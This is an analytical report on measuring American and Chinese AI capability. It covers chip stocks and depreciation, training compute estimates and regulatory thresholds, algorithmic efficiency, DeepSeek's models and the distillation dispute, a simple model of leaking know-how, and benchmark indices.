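Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, on the ground that they make little difference while sales grow so fast. The stock equation shows why. Suppose purchases grow at a continuous rate g, and a share δ of the stock disappears each year. Purchases made a years ago were smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−ga), and only a fraction e^(−δa) of those chips survives. The amount of age a in today's stock is therefore proportional to e^(−(g+δ)a), and the share under a year old is

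1 − e^(−(g+δ))

If purchases grow 3.3-fold a year (g = 1.2) and δ = 0.2, about 75 per cent of the stock is under a year old. Epoch AI more recently estimated that the computing power sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That makes g about 0.92 and the share 67 per cent, or 60 per cent with no wear (δ = 0). The sales data fit this reasonably well. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, more than 10 million were sold that year.

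The stock is so young that few chips have had time to wear out. Its size is K = I/(g + δ), where I is current purchases, g is the stock's growth rate and δ is the rate at which chips wear out. At g = 0.92, chips that last 11 years on average give a stock only 24 per cent larger than chips that last three. Settling the dispute over lifetimes would therefore hardly change estimates of American computing power.

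The dispute over chip lifetimes matters much more for a country whose purchases have stopped growing. Its stock levels off at I/δ, which is yearly purchases multiplied by the average life. If China could add only 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, the amount Huawei makes in 2026, its stock would level off at 2.6 million if chips last three years, 4.4 million if they last five and 9.7 million if they last 11. This is not a forecast, because Huawei plans to grow and has Chinese competitors. But it shows that estimates of China's strength depend far more on chip lifetimes than estimates of America's do, as long as export controls hold and American purchases keep growing. Smuggled chips may also have shorter lives. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service them and that it is unclear how well anyone else can.

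If purchases stop altogether, the result also depends on how chips fail. The table compares two cases with the same average life of five years, after a boom in which purchases grew 2.5-fold a year:

| Years after purchases stop | Stock left if 20% a year fail at any age | Stock left if every chip lasts exactly five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 98% |
| 2 | 67% | 95% |
| 3 | 55% | 85% |
| 4 | 45% | 61% |
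| 5 | 37% | 0% |

In the right-hand column, a country that stopped buying chips would lose almost none of its stock in the first two years and most of it in the fourth and fifth, because it bought most of its chips at nearly the same time. The simple stock equation cannot produce this sudden loss because its δ is constant. Real chips probably fall between the two columns, and owners who could not buy replacements would keep old chips running longer, as Goedecke expects AI companies to do if money runs short.

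A buyer that stopped expanding its stock of chips could cut its orders by more than four fifths without losing computing power. If the stock grows by 92 per cent a year during a boom (g = 0.92) and loses 20 per cent a year (δ = 0.2), the buyer must purchase 112 per cent of its stock each year. Keeping the stock constant takes only 20 per cent.

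## The largest training run as a measure

For several years, the training compute of the largest model was the usual way to say who was ahead in AI.

### How to estimate it

Developers often do not publish the number of operations, and outsiders then estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains two main methods. One counts the arithmetic:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the unit of training text is the token, a word or piece of a word. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The other method starts from the hardware:

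training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice, typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes the same two approaches in its work on the EU's legal threshold.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model allows a check of one method against the other. It has 405 billion parameters, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the training data for Llama 3 at about 15 trillion tokens. The first formula gives

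6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta ran 16,384 H100s for 54 days, which is about 76 billion chip-seconds. An H100's peak speed is about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 40 per cent utilisation the second formula gives 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. This should be lower than the total for the full run, because the 54 days covered only part of it.

Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction, with 90 per cent confidence. Its estimate for GPT-4 is in the least precise group because it relies on second-hand reports. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a factor of 3 is about eight months of growth and a factor of 31 is just over two years, so a poor estimate can place a developer two years ahead of or behind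 its true position.

The trend has continued into 2026. Parekh reports New York Times figures, based on Epoch AI's estimates, that rise from 1.8 × 10^19 operations for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 to nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra. That is about twice the 5 × 10^26 of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI had listed as the largest known run. The GPT-6 Astra figure is plausible. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president as saying the run used more than 100,000 chips. If each chip was 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and utilisation was 40 per cent, 100,000 chips would perform 10^27 operations in about four months.

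### Scaling laws and legal thresholds

Training compute became the standard measure largely because of scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score and found that the score rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. Training compute also needs no exchange rate, and a developer can calculate it before a run begins, when there is no model to test.

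Lawmakers have used training compute to set regulatory thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the EU threshold as in force and the American order as revoked. California used the same 10^26 threshold in a 2025 law on frontier developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that neither the EU rules nor the federal American rules included an independent technical way to check what developers report.

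A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. When runs grow fivefold a year, the largest becomes ten times larger in about 17 months. Llama 3 already used more than three times the EU threshold in 2024, and Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. The Act allows updates but sets no formula for them, and one proposal would raise the threshold to 10^26. Proposals for international agreements differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute. These limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra comes close to the highest.

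### A record or a running total

A training run is a one-off use of chips, so it has no level that carries over to the next year. To make training compute a state variable, a modeller has to track either the largest run so far or the running total of all runs. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the largest run so far. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* instead adds up each year's runs by country, which gives a flow, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

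Suppose country A trains one model a year, each with five times the compute of the last, until it reaches 100 units in year 0 and stops training. Country B's training runs grow at the same rate but reach only 50 units in year 0, and it then trains another 50-unit model every year.

| Measure | Country | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
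| Record | B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Running total | A | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Running total | B | 63 | 113 | 163 | 213 |
| Running total, losing half each year | A | 111 | 56 | 28 | 14 |
| Running total, losing half each year | B | 56 | 78 | 89 | 94 |

If progress is measured by the largest training run to date, A's score stays at twice B's indefinitely. If it is measured by the running total instead, B overtakes A in year 2, even though B has never trained a model as large as A's last one. If half of the total drops out each year, B overtakes A a year earlier and A's total shrinks toward zero.

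A country's largest training run so far is a better guide to its best model than its running total of compute, because two runs of 50 units don't produce a model equivalent to one from a single run of 100. The running total might represent experience in training models, but the modeller then has to decide how quickly that experience loses value, and the table shows how much the results depend on that choice.

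The size of a country's largest training run to date fits Richardson's equations badly because it cannot fall. The fatigue term −ax can make dx/dt negative, as when a heavily armed country faces a weak rival. A modeller who uses this measure has to add a rule that holds x constant in such cases. Disarmament is then impossible in the model, because a country's largest run to date would stay the same even if the country scrapped all its chips.

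The record also leaves out chips that a country keeps but does not use for a record run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one site could complete over 20 such runs a month and expected another to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027. If country A had only paused, it could beat its old record within months of starting again.

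### What the record leaves out

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then shape its behaviour in post-training, increasingly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New post-training methods then produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. With these methods, a developer could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million.

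GPT-5 is the clearest evidence that a developer's largest training run may not produce its best model. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, yet it was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to keep up the growth of earlier GPT generations. Across developers, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

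Epoch AI expected the divergence to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon use as much compute as pretraining. GPT-6 Astra supports that forecast. It used nearly 10^27 operations and, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, had the highest score on Epoch AI's capability index in September 2026, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering.

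Reasoning models also need more computation each time someone uses them, and the size of the largest training run does not include it. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason for longer or try many answers. In such a case, a country with plenty of chips might match one that has done a larger training run, at least on tasks where extra attempts help. Neither the EU Act nor the revoked American order counted the computation spent on using models.

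The size of a developer's largest training run also leaves out the experiments that led to it, so a developer could double its experiments without changing the measure. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The final runs' share is probably larger when measured in operations rather than spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

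Since 2025 the record has also become harder to observe. Leading developers seldom publish the parameters and data behind their best models, so analysts rely on executives' remarks about chips or infer compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI excludes compute figures inferred from benchmark scores from any study of how compute relates to benchmarks, because the result would be circular. Likewise, if a modeller infers a rival's compute from its capability, including that compute in an arms race model adds no information about the rival.

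Developers sometimes use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Even if they disclosed all their compute, it would be unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the large one.

### Effective compute

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Analysts allow for this with effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as

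effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

The efficiency gain is how many times more compute the older methods would have needed for the same result. If this year's methods are six times as efficient as last year's, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

To measure the gain, Ho and colleagues write a model's capability C as

C = k ln F + b

where F is its training compute, k is how strongly capability responds to compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimate k from three families of Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each family in the same way at different sizes. They then look at how fast b rises among the leading models. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central values are Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, which gives e^1.77, or about 6.

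Because k is in the exponent, small changes in it have a large effect on the estimated gain. The Llama 2 family alone gives k = 0.20 and a gain of a factor of about 4 a year, whereas Llama 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and a factor of about 20. The full range is from 1, meaning no gain, to 50.

Other estimates vary as widely. In 2024, researchers led by Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) based its estimate on the falling price of using open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models and found a 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published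 by MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has reached it. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the Rosetta Stone study's first author, gives a personal best guess that takes post-training into account.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI and others, 2024 | 2.8 |
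| *The Price of Progress* | 3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (range 1–50) |
| Anson Ho's personal best guess, February 2026 | 10 (range 2–50) |
| MIRI | 16 or 60, depending on the averaging |

MIRI's figures are high partly because of the models they start from. According to a reply to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the figures depend mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. Later models could easily match them with less. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of progress in the best methods, but they may still describe how quickly a follower can match an inefficient leader with less compute.

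The disagreement over how fast efficiency grows makes effective compute an unreliable state variable. Suppose a country repeats a training run of the same size every year with the latest methods. Its largest run stays the same size in physical compute, but after three years it has grown 27-fold in effective compute if efficiency triples each year, or 1,000-fold if efficiency grows tenfold each year.

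It is also somewhat unclear what these estimates measure. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold gain each year would make it almost a million times as efficient. Yet Anson Ho notes that the two designs are not very different, and suggests that much of the gain came from better training data. The other possible explanation is that some innovations help large runs more than small ones.

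Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing innovations from small models one at a time and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested gave a combined efficiency gain of less than 10-fold, and adding outside estimates for the rest kept the total below 100-fold. The 2024 study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

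Most of the difference seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending the trend to 2023 training runs gives an efficiency gain of about 350-fold from this change alone and 3,360-fold from all innovations together. This is a long extrapolation, since the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP and the 2023 runs were around 10^22.

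If efficiency depends on scale, multiplying both countries' compute by the same factor understates the leader's advantage. Suppose country A trains with ten times as much compute as country B, and the efficiency gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A then has 20 times B's effective compute, even if both use identical methods. Export controls that keep a country's runs small would also deprive it of part of the benefit of new algorithms.

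Measured efficiency growth also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A race model that uses effective compute therefore has to fix one reference method and apply it to both sides.

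### How well training compute predicts capability

Mertens and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They analysed the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With the developer and release period held constant, ten times more training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 per cent. Differences in compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45 per cent among the major developers. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the highest-scoring models' performance to compute.

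That last figure probably overstates the role of compute today. The last model to take the top score in their data is GPT-4.5, which relied unusually heavily on pretraining, and the data end before GPT-5 surpassed it with less training compute. Ho and colleagues attribute more of the progress to efficiency. In their data, the leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and better methods alone would have produced about 0.3 of that.

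Training compute works best for comparing models that used very different amounts of it, such as those from successive generations, and is much worse for ranking rivals of similar size. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for release date, one model could be 41 times as compute-efficient as another from the same developer (comparing the 90th percentile with the 10th). At fivefold growth a year, that gap equals 2.3 years of growth in training compute, so a country whose largest training run is a year ahead of its rival's may well have the weaker model.

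## DeepSeek, distillation and know-how that leaks

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to the best American ones using about a tenth of the training compute of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Both had open weights, so anyone could download the parameters and run or modify the model. A modeller who tracked only chips or training compute would have placed DeepSeek much further behind, partly because those measures leave out know-how, which both sides can use at once.

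### What V3 and R1 cost

DeepSeek reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s and performed no better.

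Most of this saving has a simple explanation. V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active at a time. Counting only those, the usual formula gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama used all its 405 billion parameters for every token and was trained on about as much text as V3, so it needed about 11 times as much arithmetic. It also used about 11 times as many chip-hours. Some people doubted DeepSeek's figures, but *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3 from standard scaling formulas, so the reported number is plausible and V3 fits the scaling laws.

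The $5.6 million covers much less than the cost of developing V3. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and all experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. If the final run's share of research compute matched the share Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the total would be about $25–58 million. DeepSeek also calculated the $5.6 million as if it had rented its chips. Buying 2,048 of them at the H100's 2024 price would have cost about $57 million.

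R1 started from V3's base model, the version before post-training, and took another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Again, this excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates R1's total training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and o1's, very speculatively, at ten times that. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics contest, against o1's 79.2, and 71.5 per cent on graduate-level science questions, against o1's 75.7. It was much weaker at recalling facts, scoring 30 per cent against o1's 47.

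### What was new and what was public

Most of V3's design was public before DeepSeek trained it. The Transformer and the mixture of experts both date from 2017 or earlier. DeepSeek had published two other main features with its previous model, V2, which divided the model into finer experts and used a form of attention that compresses what the model must keep in memory about earlier tokens. Other researchers had published the idea of training a model to predict several tokens ahead.

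The new parts were mostly engineering. DeepSeek showed for the first time that 8-bit arithmetic works for training at this scale, and it scheduled the work so that chips kept computing while data travelled between them, which matters when the links are slow. It also found a better way to spread tokens evenly across the model's experts. After each training step, the software slightly lowers the scores that direct tokens to overloaded experts and raises the scores for underused ones. Earlier methods added a penalty to the training objective, which could make the model worse.

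R1's main contribution was a published method for training a reasoning model. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could produce such a model, but it had not published its method. DeepSeek took V3's base model and gave it questions with checkable answers. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, a program marked them, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the mathematics contest without any worked examples in this stage. DeepSeek also used some worked examples to train R1 itself, mainly to make its reasoning easier to read.

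### The dispute over distillation

DeepSeek also measured how well R1's ability transfers through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It trained smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 examples, most of them written with an earlier version of R1. The best of the Qwen models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 per cent on the mathematics contest, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9 per cent. The examples came to about 4 billion tokens, far fewer than the 14.8 trillion used in V3's pretraining.

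American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* reports a later accusation that operators linked to Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. All of these counts come from Anthropic.

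The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in the summer of 2026. According to SCSP, K3 scores 158 on Epoch AI's capability index, five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation was the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also alleged that Moonshot had used Fable 5 to train K3. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

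China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance, as Chan reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Some Western model builders think the effect is smaller than the agencies claim. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models, argues in *How distillation is used today* (2026) that a rival's outputs are most useful for starting a model off in a new domain. The model then needs extensive reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace. He also thinks Fable 5 came too late to have influenced K3.

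*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar case. American companies pay human experts to write out solutions. Chinese companies get solutions from American models because this is cheaper, but China has plenty of experts who could write them. The developer cites R1-Zero as proof that a model can learn to reason without a rival's examples.

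R1-Zero is weaker proof than it seems. DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text from OpenAI's models. But it acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. It also says the mathematics and code in the data exposed the base model to a lot of written-out reasoning, so the model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some know-how had therefore leaked before anyone ran a campaign to extract it.

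The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1. DeepSeek can only have used them for later versions.

The number of exchanges is not a reliable measure of how much a company gains from distillation either. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. He considers this enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, but considers DeepSeek's share negligible. Yet on the same assumption DeepSeek got roughly 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, and 4 billion were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning to a smaller model. The gain depends on which outputs a company gets and whether it can use them.

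Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold. The open model Olmo 3, for example, beat similar models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. SCSP itself cautions that benchmark scores can't separate the gains due to Chinese engineering from those due to distillation. So far, the public evidence better supports the view that distillation is a valuable shortcut than the agencies' claim that it is the core of Chinese development.

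### How know-how travels and what stays behind

Besides distillation, papers spread methods and open weights spread whole models, both to and from China. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how the American company Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in post-training its own model, Inkling. American developers can also read DeepSeek's reports. Epoch AI points out that if both sides gain equally from a published method, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold.

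People carry know-how when they change jobs, but this channel probably favours the United States. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Theft differs from the other channels because the leader may not notice it. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished model at once but may still be unable to build its successor.

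Just knowing that something is possible can help a follower decide where to put its effort. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Several companies likewise had reasoning models within months of o1. Export controls can't stop followers from learning this way unless the leader also keeps its results secret.

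Skill is harder to transfer than any of this. Lambert reports that training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the student worse, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, so teams have to experiment to find it. The Zyphra developer says the hard parts of reinforcement learning are building varied tasks that a model can't cheat on and marking its answers reliably, which each company has to learn for itself. Leaders can also keep methods and models to themselves. OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning from users, and in October 2026 Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, to make reasoning harder to extract, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

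Knowledge is also of limited use without compute. A follower that learned a new method on the day of its release would still need to run experiments to make it work, and then perhaps three months for a training run. DeepSeek's chief executive said money had never been the company's problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Similarly, The Business Times reported that Moonshot feared much longer gaps between releases without its overseas chips.

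### A stock with leakage

Let x be the know-how of the leader, country A, and y that of the follower, country B. Both are in natural-log units, so a gap of 0.7 means that A's methods are about twice as efficient as B's. The leader's level grows at a constant rate r. The follower's grows through its own work at a rate r_B, and through leakage, which closes the gap at a rate λ (lambda) per year:

dx/dt = r

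dy/dt = r_B + λ(x − y)

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a similar term for diffusion. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the gap G = x − y:

dG/dt = (r − r_B) − λG

The gap stops changing when leakage just makes up for the follower's slower work, which happens at

G = (r − r_B)/λ

If r = 1.1, the leader's efficiency triples each year, in line with the lower estimates of algorithmic progress. With r_B = 0.5 and λ = 1, the gap settles at 0.6, so A's methods are 1.8 times as efficient as B's. The lag, which is the time since A was where B is now, equals the gap divided by the leader's growth rate. This gives 0.6/1.1 = 0.55 years, or about six and a half months. Without leakage, the gap would keep growing by 0.6 every year.

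| Follower's own growth (r_B) | Leakage (λ) | Leader's efficiency advantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 times | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 times | 6.5 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.3 times | 13 months |
| 0 | 1 | 3.0 times | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 times | 6.5 months |

Halving the leakage doubles the lag to 13 months, while stopping all of the follower's own research would lengthen it to 12. In this model, a country that only copies still progresses as fast as the leader but stays 1/λ years behind.

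The second and last rows of the table have the same lag, although the follower in the last row does far more of its own work. A steady lag therefore can't show who is right about distillation. The lags would differ only if leakage stopped. After a year without it, the lag would be 13 months in the second row and about 10 in the last. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that losing access to distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies. Anthropic's new safeguards might have tested this, but the American rule on rented chips followed a month later. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

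The safeguards may also fail to reduce λ by much. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that companies can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct extraction. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill against distillation, had not passed Congress by mid-November, when Hansen argued for it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

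The gap equation has the same form as the stock equation for chips or tanks, with λ in place of depreciation. The lead shrinks even though the leader keeps all its know-how. If A makes a breakthrough worth one extra log unit, only 0.37 of that advantage is left after a year at λ = 1.

Leakage also changes the meaning of Richardson's reaction term. The follower's equation, dy/dt = λx − λy + r_B, has the same form as his, but λx now represents leaked know-how rather than fear. In Richardson's model, a rival's arms make a country build more at its own expense. Here the rival's progress raises the country's level without any spending on its part, so the country may need to do less.

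Suppose B's planners do fear A, and want their know-how to grow at a rate h + kG, where h is a grievance and k the strength of their reaction. Leakage supplies λG of this growth, so the work they have to do themselves is

h + kG − λG = h + (k − λ)G

If λ is larger than k, B's own effort falls when A pulls ahead, the opposite of what Richardson's equation predicts. With k = 0.4 and λ = 1, a gap that widens by 0.1 reduces B's own effort by 0.06. If B's planners instead ignore leakage and supply the full h + kG themselves, B's level grows at h + (k + λ)G. A researcher who looked only at the two countries' levels would then attribute the leakage to fear and estimate a reaction coefficient of 1.4, when the true one is 0.4.

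The equation treats λ as a constant, but a follower with too few chips or too little skill could not absorb all the know-how that reaches it. It also treats know-how as one quantity that flows one way, but a follower can be behind overall and still have methods its rival wants, as DeepSeek did.

### Trading know-how for restraint

A leader might also share know-how on purpose. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a leader who shares knowledge with a laggard in return for the laggard's promise not to race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency because the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which countries that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology.

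Each of two states has a stock of knowledge, counted in whole units. In every period each decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research may add a unit, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. The leader then chooses how many units to share. Any new discovery at the frontier may turn out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race, but nobody knows in advance which one. From then on the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser suffers a loss.

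The states also benefit from knowledge during the race. A unit of knowledge that both states have is worth α, which they split, and a unit that only the leader has is worth α to the leader alone. If the leader has ten units and the laggard eight, the leader earns 4α + 2α = 6α per period and the laggard 4α.

Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing. Money would not work as well as knowledge, because a leader who paid the laggard to stop would soon be so far ahead that it no longer needed to pay. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again.

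Whether the deal holds depends on the gap between leader and laggard. When ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard who is far enough behind gives up or accepts the deal. When they are worth more and the stakes of winning are high, the deal holds only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, it works only at a gap of two units. At one unit the laggard would rather try to overtake, and at three or more the leader has too little to fear from a race.

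In the draft, knowledge moves only when the leader chooses to share it. If knowledge also leaked, the laggard would get some of it anyway and the leader would have less to offer. The gap might then shrink until the laggard preferred to race. The draft also gives both states the same chance of a discovery whenever they do research, so it cannot represent a tenfold difference in compute.

Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure a unit of knowledge in practice. They suggest, among other options, that the leader could share all its research up to a certain date, which would avoid having to measure knowledge at all. If that date moved forward with the calendar, the agreement would keep the lag between the two countries constant.

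## Benchmark indices and the gap between American and Chinese models

To hold a lag constant, two governments would have to measure it with a score for what each country's models can do. Analysts mostly use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

### How the three scores work

Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the ECI puts 41 benchmarks on one scale. A plain average would not work, because few models have been evaluated on every benchmark and because the best models approach the maximum score on most benchmarks within one to three years, by Epoch AI's estimate.

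The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α (alpha). The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, by finding the values that best explain a table of test results. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one make it possible to place the two on the same scale. The estimate does not use training compute, release date or developer.

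The same lead on the index produces different score gaps on different benchmarks. Suppose one model is five index points ahead of another and scores 50 per cent on a benchmark. The weaker model should score about 26 per cent if the benchmark's slope is steep (0.21, as for ARC-AGI's puzzles) but about 40 per cent if it is shallow (0.08, as for WeirdML).

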